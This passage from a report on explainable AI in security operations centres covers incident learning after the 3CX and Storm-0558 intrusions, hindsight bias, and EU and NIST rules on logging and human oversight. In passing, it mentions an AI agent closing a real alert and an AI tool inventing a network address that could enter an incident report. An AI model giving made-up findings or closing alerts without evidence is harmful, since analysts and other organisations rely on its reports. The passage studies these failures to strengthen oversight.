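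By March 2024, Microsoft had changed its policy on access to detailed logs. The Board writes that Microsoft had sold them as part of a paid package "until recently". The change helps customers investigate future intrusions, but it can't recover the Commerce Department's missing weeks of logs.

### Incident learning, step by step

Incident learning means using the record of an intrusion or near miss to change detection, procedures and tools. NIST, the US standards agency, covers it in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), published in final form in April 2025 as SP 800-61 Revision 3. The guidance advises teams to share many lessons as soon as they find them, because recovery now often takes weeks or months. The 2012 edition left lessons until the end because most incidents then were over in a day or two.

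The guidance sets out what a team should achieve and leaves the technical details to other documents, since these change too quickly. For a SOC that uses machine learning, its recommendations translate into five steps:

1. Preserve what the tool displayed, the data behind it, the analyst's decision and the reasons for it.
2. Reconstruct the sequence of events and find where the warning was lost.
3. Change whatever failed, which may be the detector, the log, the display or the procedure.
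4. Test the change on old data.
5. Give each remaining task an owner and a date, and check that it happened.

Nelson and colleagues recommend preserving both the incident data and a record of the investigators' actions, so that others can check where everything came from and that nobody has altered it. For an AI tool, this should include the exact text and scores shown on screen, the versions of the model and rules, the alert threshold, and the result of every look-up. AI agents with an evidence trail already save much of this.

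Teams have to record a detector's verdict and explanation early, because a vendor may update the detector within hours of an attack. Anyone who scans the 3CX app today will get a confident verdict of malware, which does not show what a customer saw on 22 March. Teams also can't rely on recreating an explanation later, because methods such as LIME can give different reasons on each run, as Warnecke and colleagues found.

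The second step matters because a warning can be lost in several places, each of which needs a different remedy.

| Where the warning was lost | Example | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody recorded the activity | The Commerce Department's mailboxes before 23 June | Collect the log and keep it longer |
| The log existed, but nobody analysed it | Organisations that paid for MailItemsAccessed and did not use it | Write a rule or train a detector |
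| A tool raised an alert, but nobody acted on it for hours | The PostgreSQL break-in at NCSA | Rank alerts better or add staff |
| Someone saw the alert and dismissed it | The 3CX forum | Show evidence that could settle the question, and send doubtful cases to someone who can check |
| The victim did not believe the warning | Microsoft's notices to account holders | Use a channel that people can verify |

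The last row is another case of a correct alarm without convincing reasons. Some victims told the FBI that they had taken Microsoft's notices for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he ignored its link and changed the password directly.

### Testing a change on old data

After changing a detector, a team can run the old and new versions on the same stored data and compare the alerts. Suppose a company writes a rule after the 3CX incident that flags any recently updated program that runs hidden code in memory. On the last 90 days of data, the rule flags the 3CX app and 44 harmless programs. That is one alert every two days, few enough for analysts to investigate properly. If the rule flagged 9,000 programs, or 100 a day, analysts would soon ignore it or switch it off.

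Old data gives a good estimate of false alarms but a poor one of how many attacks the rule will catch, because the team wrote the rule with this attack in mind. A list of the 21 domain names that CrowdStrike published would also have a perfect score on the 3CX attack, but attackers could defeat it by registering new names. A fairer test would use attacks that the team did not draw on when writing the rule, including older ones that the previous version caught, in case the change has made the detector miss them.

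The team can also stage an attack, as CISA did when it imitated the email theft. Without the stolen key, CISA could not forge a token, but it could copy how the intruders had extracted the email. Investigators later examined the intruders' tools and confirmed that the imitation was accurate apart from the token. A test like this checks the log as well as the rule, because no change to the detector will help if the staged theft leaves no log entry.

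All of this depends on how long an organisation keeps its data. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days cannot test a new rule on an attack it discovers in the sixth week.

### Hindsight bias

Hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was once we know it, can easily spoil an investigation. Anyone who now reads "penetration framework or shellcode" next to the name 3CX knows that the alarm was real, but the forum's moderators saw a generic label on a program they knew well.

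The State Department's analysts deserve credit for investigating, but knowing the outcome also makes their decision look better. They had a moderate-priority alert from a rule with a history of false positives. If the activity had been harmless, investigating it would have wasted a holiday weekend, and nobody outside the department would have heard about it. Reviewers who examine only the alerts that proved real will conclude that analysts should investigate every alert, which no SOC has the staff to do.

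With the preserved display, a team can review the decision more fairly by mixing the original alert with others from the same week and giving them to analysts who do not know the outcome. If most of them also close it, the fault probably lies in what the tool showed rather than in the analyst who first closed it. If most of them escalate it, the team can ask what they noticed and teach others to look for it.

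In NIST's guidance, Nelson and colleagues advise teams to consider known false positives when deciding whether to declare an incident. This is sensible because a rule's record helps establish the base rate. Yet past false positives could also have justified closing Big Yellow Taxi's alerts unread. A rule's poor record is a reason to give its alerts lower priority, but closing an alert still requires evidence about that particular alert.

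### Lessons that nobody applied

The Board attributes the email theft partly to Microsoft's failure to apply lessons it had had years to act on. Investigators link Storm-0558 to attacks on Google and other companies in 2009, and to the theft of secret keys from the security company RSA in 2011. Other large cloud providers redesigned their identity systems in response. Microsoft automated the replacement of signing keys in its system for organisations and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. In 2021, after a manual replacement contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing the consumer keys. The 2016 key, which it had meant to retire in March 2021, stayed valid.

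3CX has made at least one relevant change. Its forum now has a *Security / Anti Virus Alerts* section where customers can report such alarms. Staff promise to monitor these reports and to pass each alert to the company whose product raised it. This is useful if the alert is a mistake, but if it is real, someone at 3CX has to examine the app.

An undated thread on the forum, *False positive EDR System Alert*, shows how easily the old habit can persist. A customer reported that ESET had flagged the desktop app. Staff asked which version was installed, then closed the case as a false positive because they had received no update and no similar reports, and referred the customer to ESET. The alarm may well have been false, but neither reason was evidence about the app. The customer who posted on 22 March 2023 also knew of no similar reports.

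Nelson and colleagues recommend an after-action report on what happened, what the team did and what it learned. They also advise tracking each task's status and expected date during the response. Tracking lessons the same way would help, because they are easy to forget once normal work resumes.

Some lessons can become automatic checks, which keep working after the people who remember the incident have left. Microsoft had no automatic alert for the age of its active consumer keys. A daily alarm for any key still active after its retirement date would have been simple to build, and would have needed only the key's name and two dates to explain it.

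## What laws and standards require of these tools

The Cyber Safety Review Board could recommend keeping logs longer and controlling keys better, but it had no power to order either. European Union law now imposes some duties of this kind. The main American documents on explaining AI are advisory.

| Rule | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | Organisations that supply or use AI help their staff to understand it | In force |
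| AI Act, Articles 12 to 14 | High-risk AI systems keep logs, come with usable information and allow human oversight | Law, but applies only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| NIS 2 Directive, Article 23 | Organisations in important sectors report serious incidents | In force through national laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | In force since 11 September 2026 |
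| Cyber Resilience Act, product requirements | Products meet security requirements, including a record of activity | Law, but applies only from 11 December 2027 |
| NIST's four principles and Cyber AI Profile | AI systems give sound explanations; organisations manage the security risks and uses of AI | Voluntary |

No duty now in force requires a detection tool to explain its alerts. Articles 12 to 14 of the AI Act come closest, but they will not apply to most tools used in security operations centres.

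### Logs, information and oversight

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI (European Union, 2024), applies many of its strictest requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. Some duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and others on the deployer, which uses it. When a SOC buys a detector, the vendor is the provider and the SOC's organisation is the deployer.

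Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people recognise risks and monitor the system in use. Related articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. For most systems, the Act does not specify what each entry must contain. Nobody could reconstruct an incident from only the time and verdict of each alert, but a vendor could argue that recording these is enough to comply.

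Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations, how to read its logs, and any ability it has to explain its output. A manual can cover most of this without explaining any particular alert. An accurate manual can also mislead. TalTech's 99.6% figure, for example, came from a test in which half the groups of alerts were important, a far higher share than in a real queue.

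Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system while it runs. It lists five things the system must enable them to do, "as appropriate and proportionate" (European Commission, *Article 14*). The right-hand column gives an example of each for a SOC.

| What overseers must be able to do | Example in a SOC |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions | Notice that a detector's alerts changed after the vendor retrained it |
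| Remain aware of automation bias | Check some "harmless" verdicts against the logs |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a high anomaly score means "unusual", not "probably an attack" |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reopen an alert that an AI agent has closed |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Suspend automatic blocking but keep recording |

The second item requires only awareness, which may not be enough. The analysts in Bono's trial knew the agent was sometimes wrong, but seeing its verdict still made them more likely to miss the planted attack.

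### A later start and a weaker training duty

Articles 12 to 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as critical infrastructure. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up the necessary authorities.

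Systems already on the market by the deadline are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells one copy before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards. Security vendors retrain their detectors often and could argue that routine retraining leaves the design unchanged. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they were exempt until then.

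The same amendment weakened Article 4, one of the few parts of the AI Act that apply to an ordinary SOC today. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI had sufficient "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. A SOC could reasonably meet this duty by teaching analysts what its detector's scores mean. Several of the US Navy analysts who tested Situ did not know what that tool's scores meant.

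### Why most SOC tools are not high-risk

Annex III of the EU AI Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Under recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. A recital guides the interpretation of a law but does not create duties.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe a safety component as something that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure to prevent injury and property damage. A fire alarm in a data centre does this. A tool that detects stolen passwords protects the infrastructure at most indirectly, because someone still has to act on its alert. The draft also limits this category to organisations that an EU country has formally designated as critical,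 so the same product could be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

The European Commission published the draft for comment in May 2026, and it is not binding. Its examples for electricity, which also appear in the Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, show how hard the distinction is to make.

| AI system | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Cameras, radar and drone controls that protect a site's perimeter | Yes |
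| A monitor that looks for intrusions in a grid's communication network and alerts security staff | No |
| A detector of anomalies in grid data that supports decisions about load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| A detector of anomalies in grid data that an operator then checks | No |

A camera system that spots an intruder at a substation's fence is high-risk, but a program that spots an intruder in the substation's network is not, even though an attacker in the network may be able to do more damage. A tool that helps an operator check an anomaly is also almost the same system as one that helps the operator decide about load or shutdown, since operators often check anomalies to make that decision.

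The word "solely" in recital 55 leaves other cases borderline. A detector that watches pressure readings at a waterworks may find both failing pumps and tampering by hackers, so it does not serve cybersecurity alone. Tools that respond automatically are also borderline. The Commission's network monitor is separate from the systems that control the grid and only sends alerts. If such a tool could cut off a controller by itself, a false alarm might stop a pump. The amended definition of a safety component covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever its purpose. Vendors of tools that automatically block industrial systems therefore have less reason to rely on the exemption.

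AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an outside assessment. Recital 55 deals with critical infrastructure, so its exemption does not automatically apply here. The Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes that AI used for cybersecurity may be covered under the draft guidance on products. According to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*, an earlier preliminary document had already treated AI cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk. The amended definition makes this harder to argue for a smart speaker, since a hacked speaker rarely injures anyone, but it is easier to argue for software that can halt an insulin pump when it suspects tampering.

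Annex III also covers AI intended to monitor and evaluate the behaviour of employees. A tool that scores staff to find those who might steal data could be covered, even though its purpose is security. A SOC that buys one should ask the vendor how it is classified.

### What an incident report demands of a detection tool

Laws on security incidents require a security operations centre (SOC) to provide information, whatever tools it uses. The European Union (2022) adopted the NIS 2 Directive to raise the general level of cybersecurity. The directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport. EU countries had until October 2024 to turn it into national law, and several missed the deadline.

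Article 23 covers significant incidents, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes as events that have caused or could cause severe operational disruption, financial loss or damage to others. The organisation must send three reports to its national authority or incident response team. Each report requires different evidence from the detection tool and the underlying logs.

| Deadline | What the report must contain | What an analyst must be able to retrieve |
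|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after becoming aware of the incident | Where applicable, whether someone is suspected of causing it unlawfully or maliciously, and whether it could affect other countries | The original events behind the alert, the machines and accounts involved, and evidence that rules out a benign trigger |
| 72 hours after becoming aware | A first assessment of severity and impact, and any available indicators of compromise | Every machine with the same activity, and the exact addresses, domains and file fingerprints from the logs |
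| One month after the 72-hour report | A detailed description, the likely type of threat or root cause, the remedies, and any effects in other countries | Logs from before the first alert, what the tool displayed at the time, and who decided what |

Indicators of compromise are traces of an attack that other organisations can search for in their own systems. If an analyst had copied the Companion's made-up tunnel address into a report as an indicator, other organisations might have wasted time searching for it or blocked an innocent developer. Analysts should therefore be able to trace every indicator to a log entry.

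The directive does not apply to NCSA, an American research centre, but the break-in there shows how demanding these deadlines can be. An analyst recognised the attack at 07:11, so the early warning would have been due by 07:11 the next day. The team could have met that deadline easily, because outside vendors confirmed within hours that a downloaded file was malicious. The 72-hour report would have been harder, because Zeek's scanning alerts did not list the scanned machines and analysts would have had to search the connection logs. The final report would have been due in December or the first days of January. The forensic snapshot was not ready until 23 December, which would have left the team at most two weeks.

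The directive requires only the *likely* threat or root cause, which is sensible because NCSA's staff could not always establish how or when an attacker had got in. If the incident is ongoing when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report then and a final report after dealing with the incident.

SHAP scores or attention weights would add little to any of these reports, because the authority needs to know what happened on the network. They may still help an analyst find the relevant log entry.

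The 24-hour and 72-hour periods start when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, and that moment can be disputed. At NCSA, an analyst recognised the attack hours after the first alert. It may be harder to establish when a SOC became aware if an AI agent closed the alert on Monday and an analyst discovered the mistake on Friday. The SOC would then need a record of what the agent found on Monday, whether a person saw it, and why the agent closed the alert.

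Analysts also should not wait for a full explanation before sending the first report. Recital 102, in the European Union's *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110*, limits the early warning to the necessary information. At this stage, a tool that quickly exports the original events and a list of affected machines is more useful than one that takes a day to write a polished account.

### Security products as regulated products

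The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the companies that make the tools. The European Union (2024) adopted it to set security requirements for hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. It classes some products as "important" because a weakness in them could endanger many other systems:

- SIEM systems and software that finds, removes or quarantines malware are in class I. Their manufacturers can assess the products themselves if they fully apply recognised European standards or certification schemes. Otherwise an outside body must take part.
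- Firewalls and systems that detect or prevent intrusions are in class II, for which an outside assessment or a European security certificate is compulsory.

Open-source products in both classes can use self-assessment if their technical documentation is public. A SIEM that a customer uses only as a cloud service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, though cloud providers have duties under NIS 2. The AI Act's list of product laws does not include the Cyber Resilience Act, so a detector does not become high-risk AI just because it is classed as "important".

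From 11 December 2027, a product must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access or changes to data, services or functions, if its risk assessment shows that the requirement applies. Users must be able to opt out. In a SIEM, such a record could show who switched off a detection rule or created an exception for a program, and when, which would help a team find out why it received no warning. The requirement does not cover the reasons for an alert, so a classifier could comply and still give its users only a score.

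Manufacturers' reporting duties already apply, even to products sold before 2027. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, or of a severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for a vulnerability, or one month after the notification for an incident. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

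A repeat of the 3CX attack would very probably count as a severe incident, because the definition includes events that put malicious code into a product. 3CX would have to warn the authorities within a day of becoming aware of it. But lawyers could argue about whether a customer's post on a support forum makes a manufacturer aware. The duty gives companies a good reason to pass such posts to someone who can investigate them.

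The European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, where the two sets of requirements overlap. The system must still meet the AI Act's duties on logs, information and human oversight.

### NIST's principles, applied to one alert

NIST cannot impose its guidance on private SOCs, but its documents often shape contracts and company policies. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Phillips, Hahn and colleagues at NIST, describes what a good explanation requires. The table applies its principles to the alert in which SentinelOne labelled the 3CX app "penetration framework or shellcode".

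| Principle | Meaning | The 3CX alert |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | The system supplies evidence or reasons for its output | Barely met, since the label gave a category but did not identify the code that caused the alert |
| Meaningful | The intended readers can understand the explanation | Partly met, since a security analyst knows these terms but someone who manages office telephones may not |
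| Explanation accuracy | The explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output | Unknown to customers, who could see that an alert had fired but not what had triggered it |
| Knowledge limits | The system works only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it is confident enough | Not shown, since the label did not indicate how well the detector could tell an attack from the code that Electron programs normally generate |

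The third principle is NIST's version of fidelity. The fourth would have helped most on 22 March. If the alert had included how often this detection wrongly flagged Electron programs, customers could have judged whether a false positive was likely. A low rate would have been a strong reason to leave the app in quarantine.

An alert that satisfied all four principles could still have left customers unsure, because they needed to know whether the bundled library matched a clean copy. That was a fact about 3CX's software, not SentinelOne's detector. The principles apply to what an AI system produces and how it works, so they do not require the context that analysts in the interview studies most often lacked.

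NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026, with a further draft to follow. The profile adapts NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The second task is the relevant one for a SOC. Because the profile describes outcomes for an organisation to work towards, a vendor cannot cite it as proof that a particular explanation is good enough.

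In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies and several partners published principles for using AI in operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment such as pumps and power stations. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for decisions and to plan for AI failures. This advice is directly relevant to a SOC that wants an agent to isolate industrial machines, and less relevant to one that uses an agent to draft tickets.

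### Understanding or paperwork

Critics doubt that a legal duty of oversight makes people oversee AI well. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economics institute in Germany, says in the IAPP article *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, adds that people trust accurate systems more and so notice fewer of their failures. Oversight may therefore get harder as the tools improve. The essay goes too far in claiming that Article 14 does not acknowledge such problems, because Article 14 names automation bias, but the essay is right that awareness of a bias does not remove it.

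Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the Act for placing the duty to enable awareness of automation bias mainly on providers, when the bias also depends on how and where people use the system. A vendor can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot give a SOC more analysts or more time for each alert. The Act does require deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards draw on research into how people work with AI.

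The experiment by Moosmann and colleagues suggests how a SOC could comply with a rule without giving useful reasons for its decisions. If the rule required a written reason for every closed alert, "Everything is normal" would satisfy it. A paragraph from a language model would too, and it would look more convincing to an auditor. EU lawmakers accepted a version of this objection when they softened the AI literacy duty, partly because of the burden on smaller companies.

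Some rules require records that can serve as evidence whether or not anyone understands the tool when it raises an alert. The State Department's log of access to its mailboxes is an example. A rule that requires such logs does not depend on an analyst's attention or good faith, and an inspector can check whether the entries exist.

Inspectors can test oversight in a similar way. They could pick ten closed alerts at random and ask the SOC for the log entry or asset record that justified closing each one. They could also plant a few wrong verdicts, as Bono did, and count how many the analysts catch. A signed oversight policy and a list of training dates would not be enough to pass either test.
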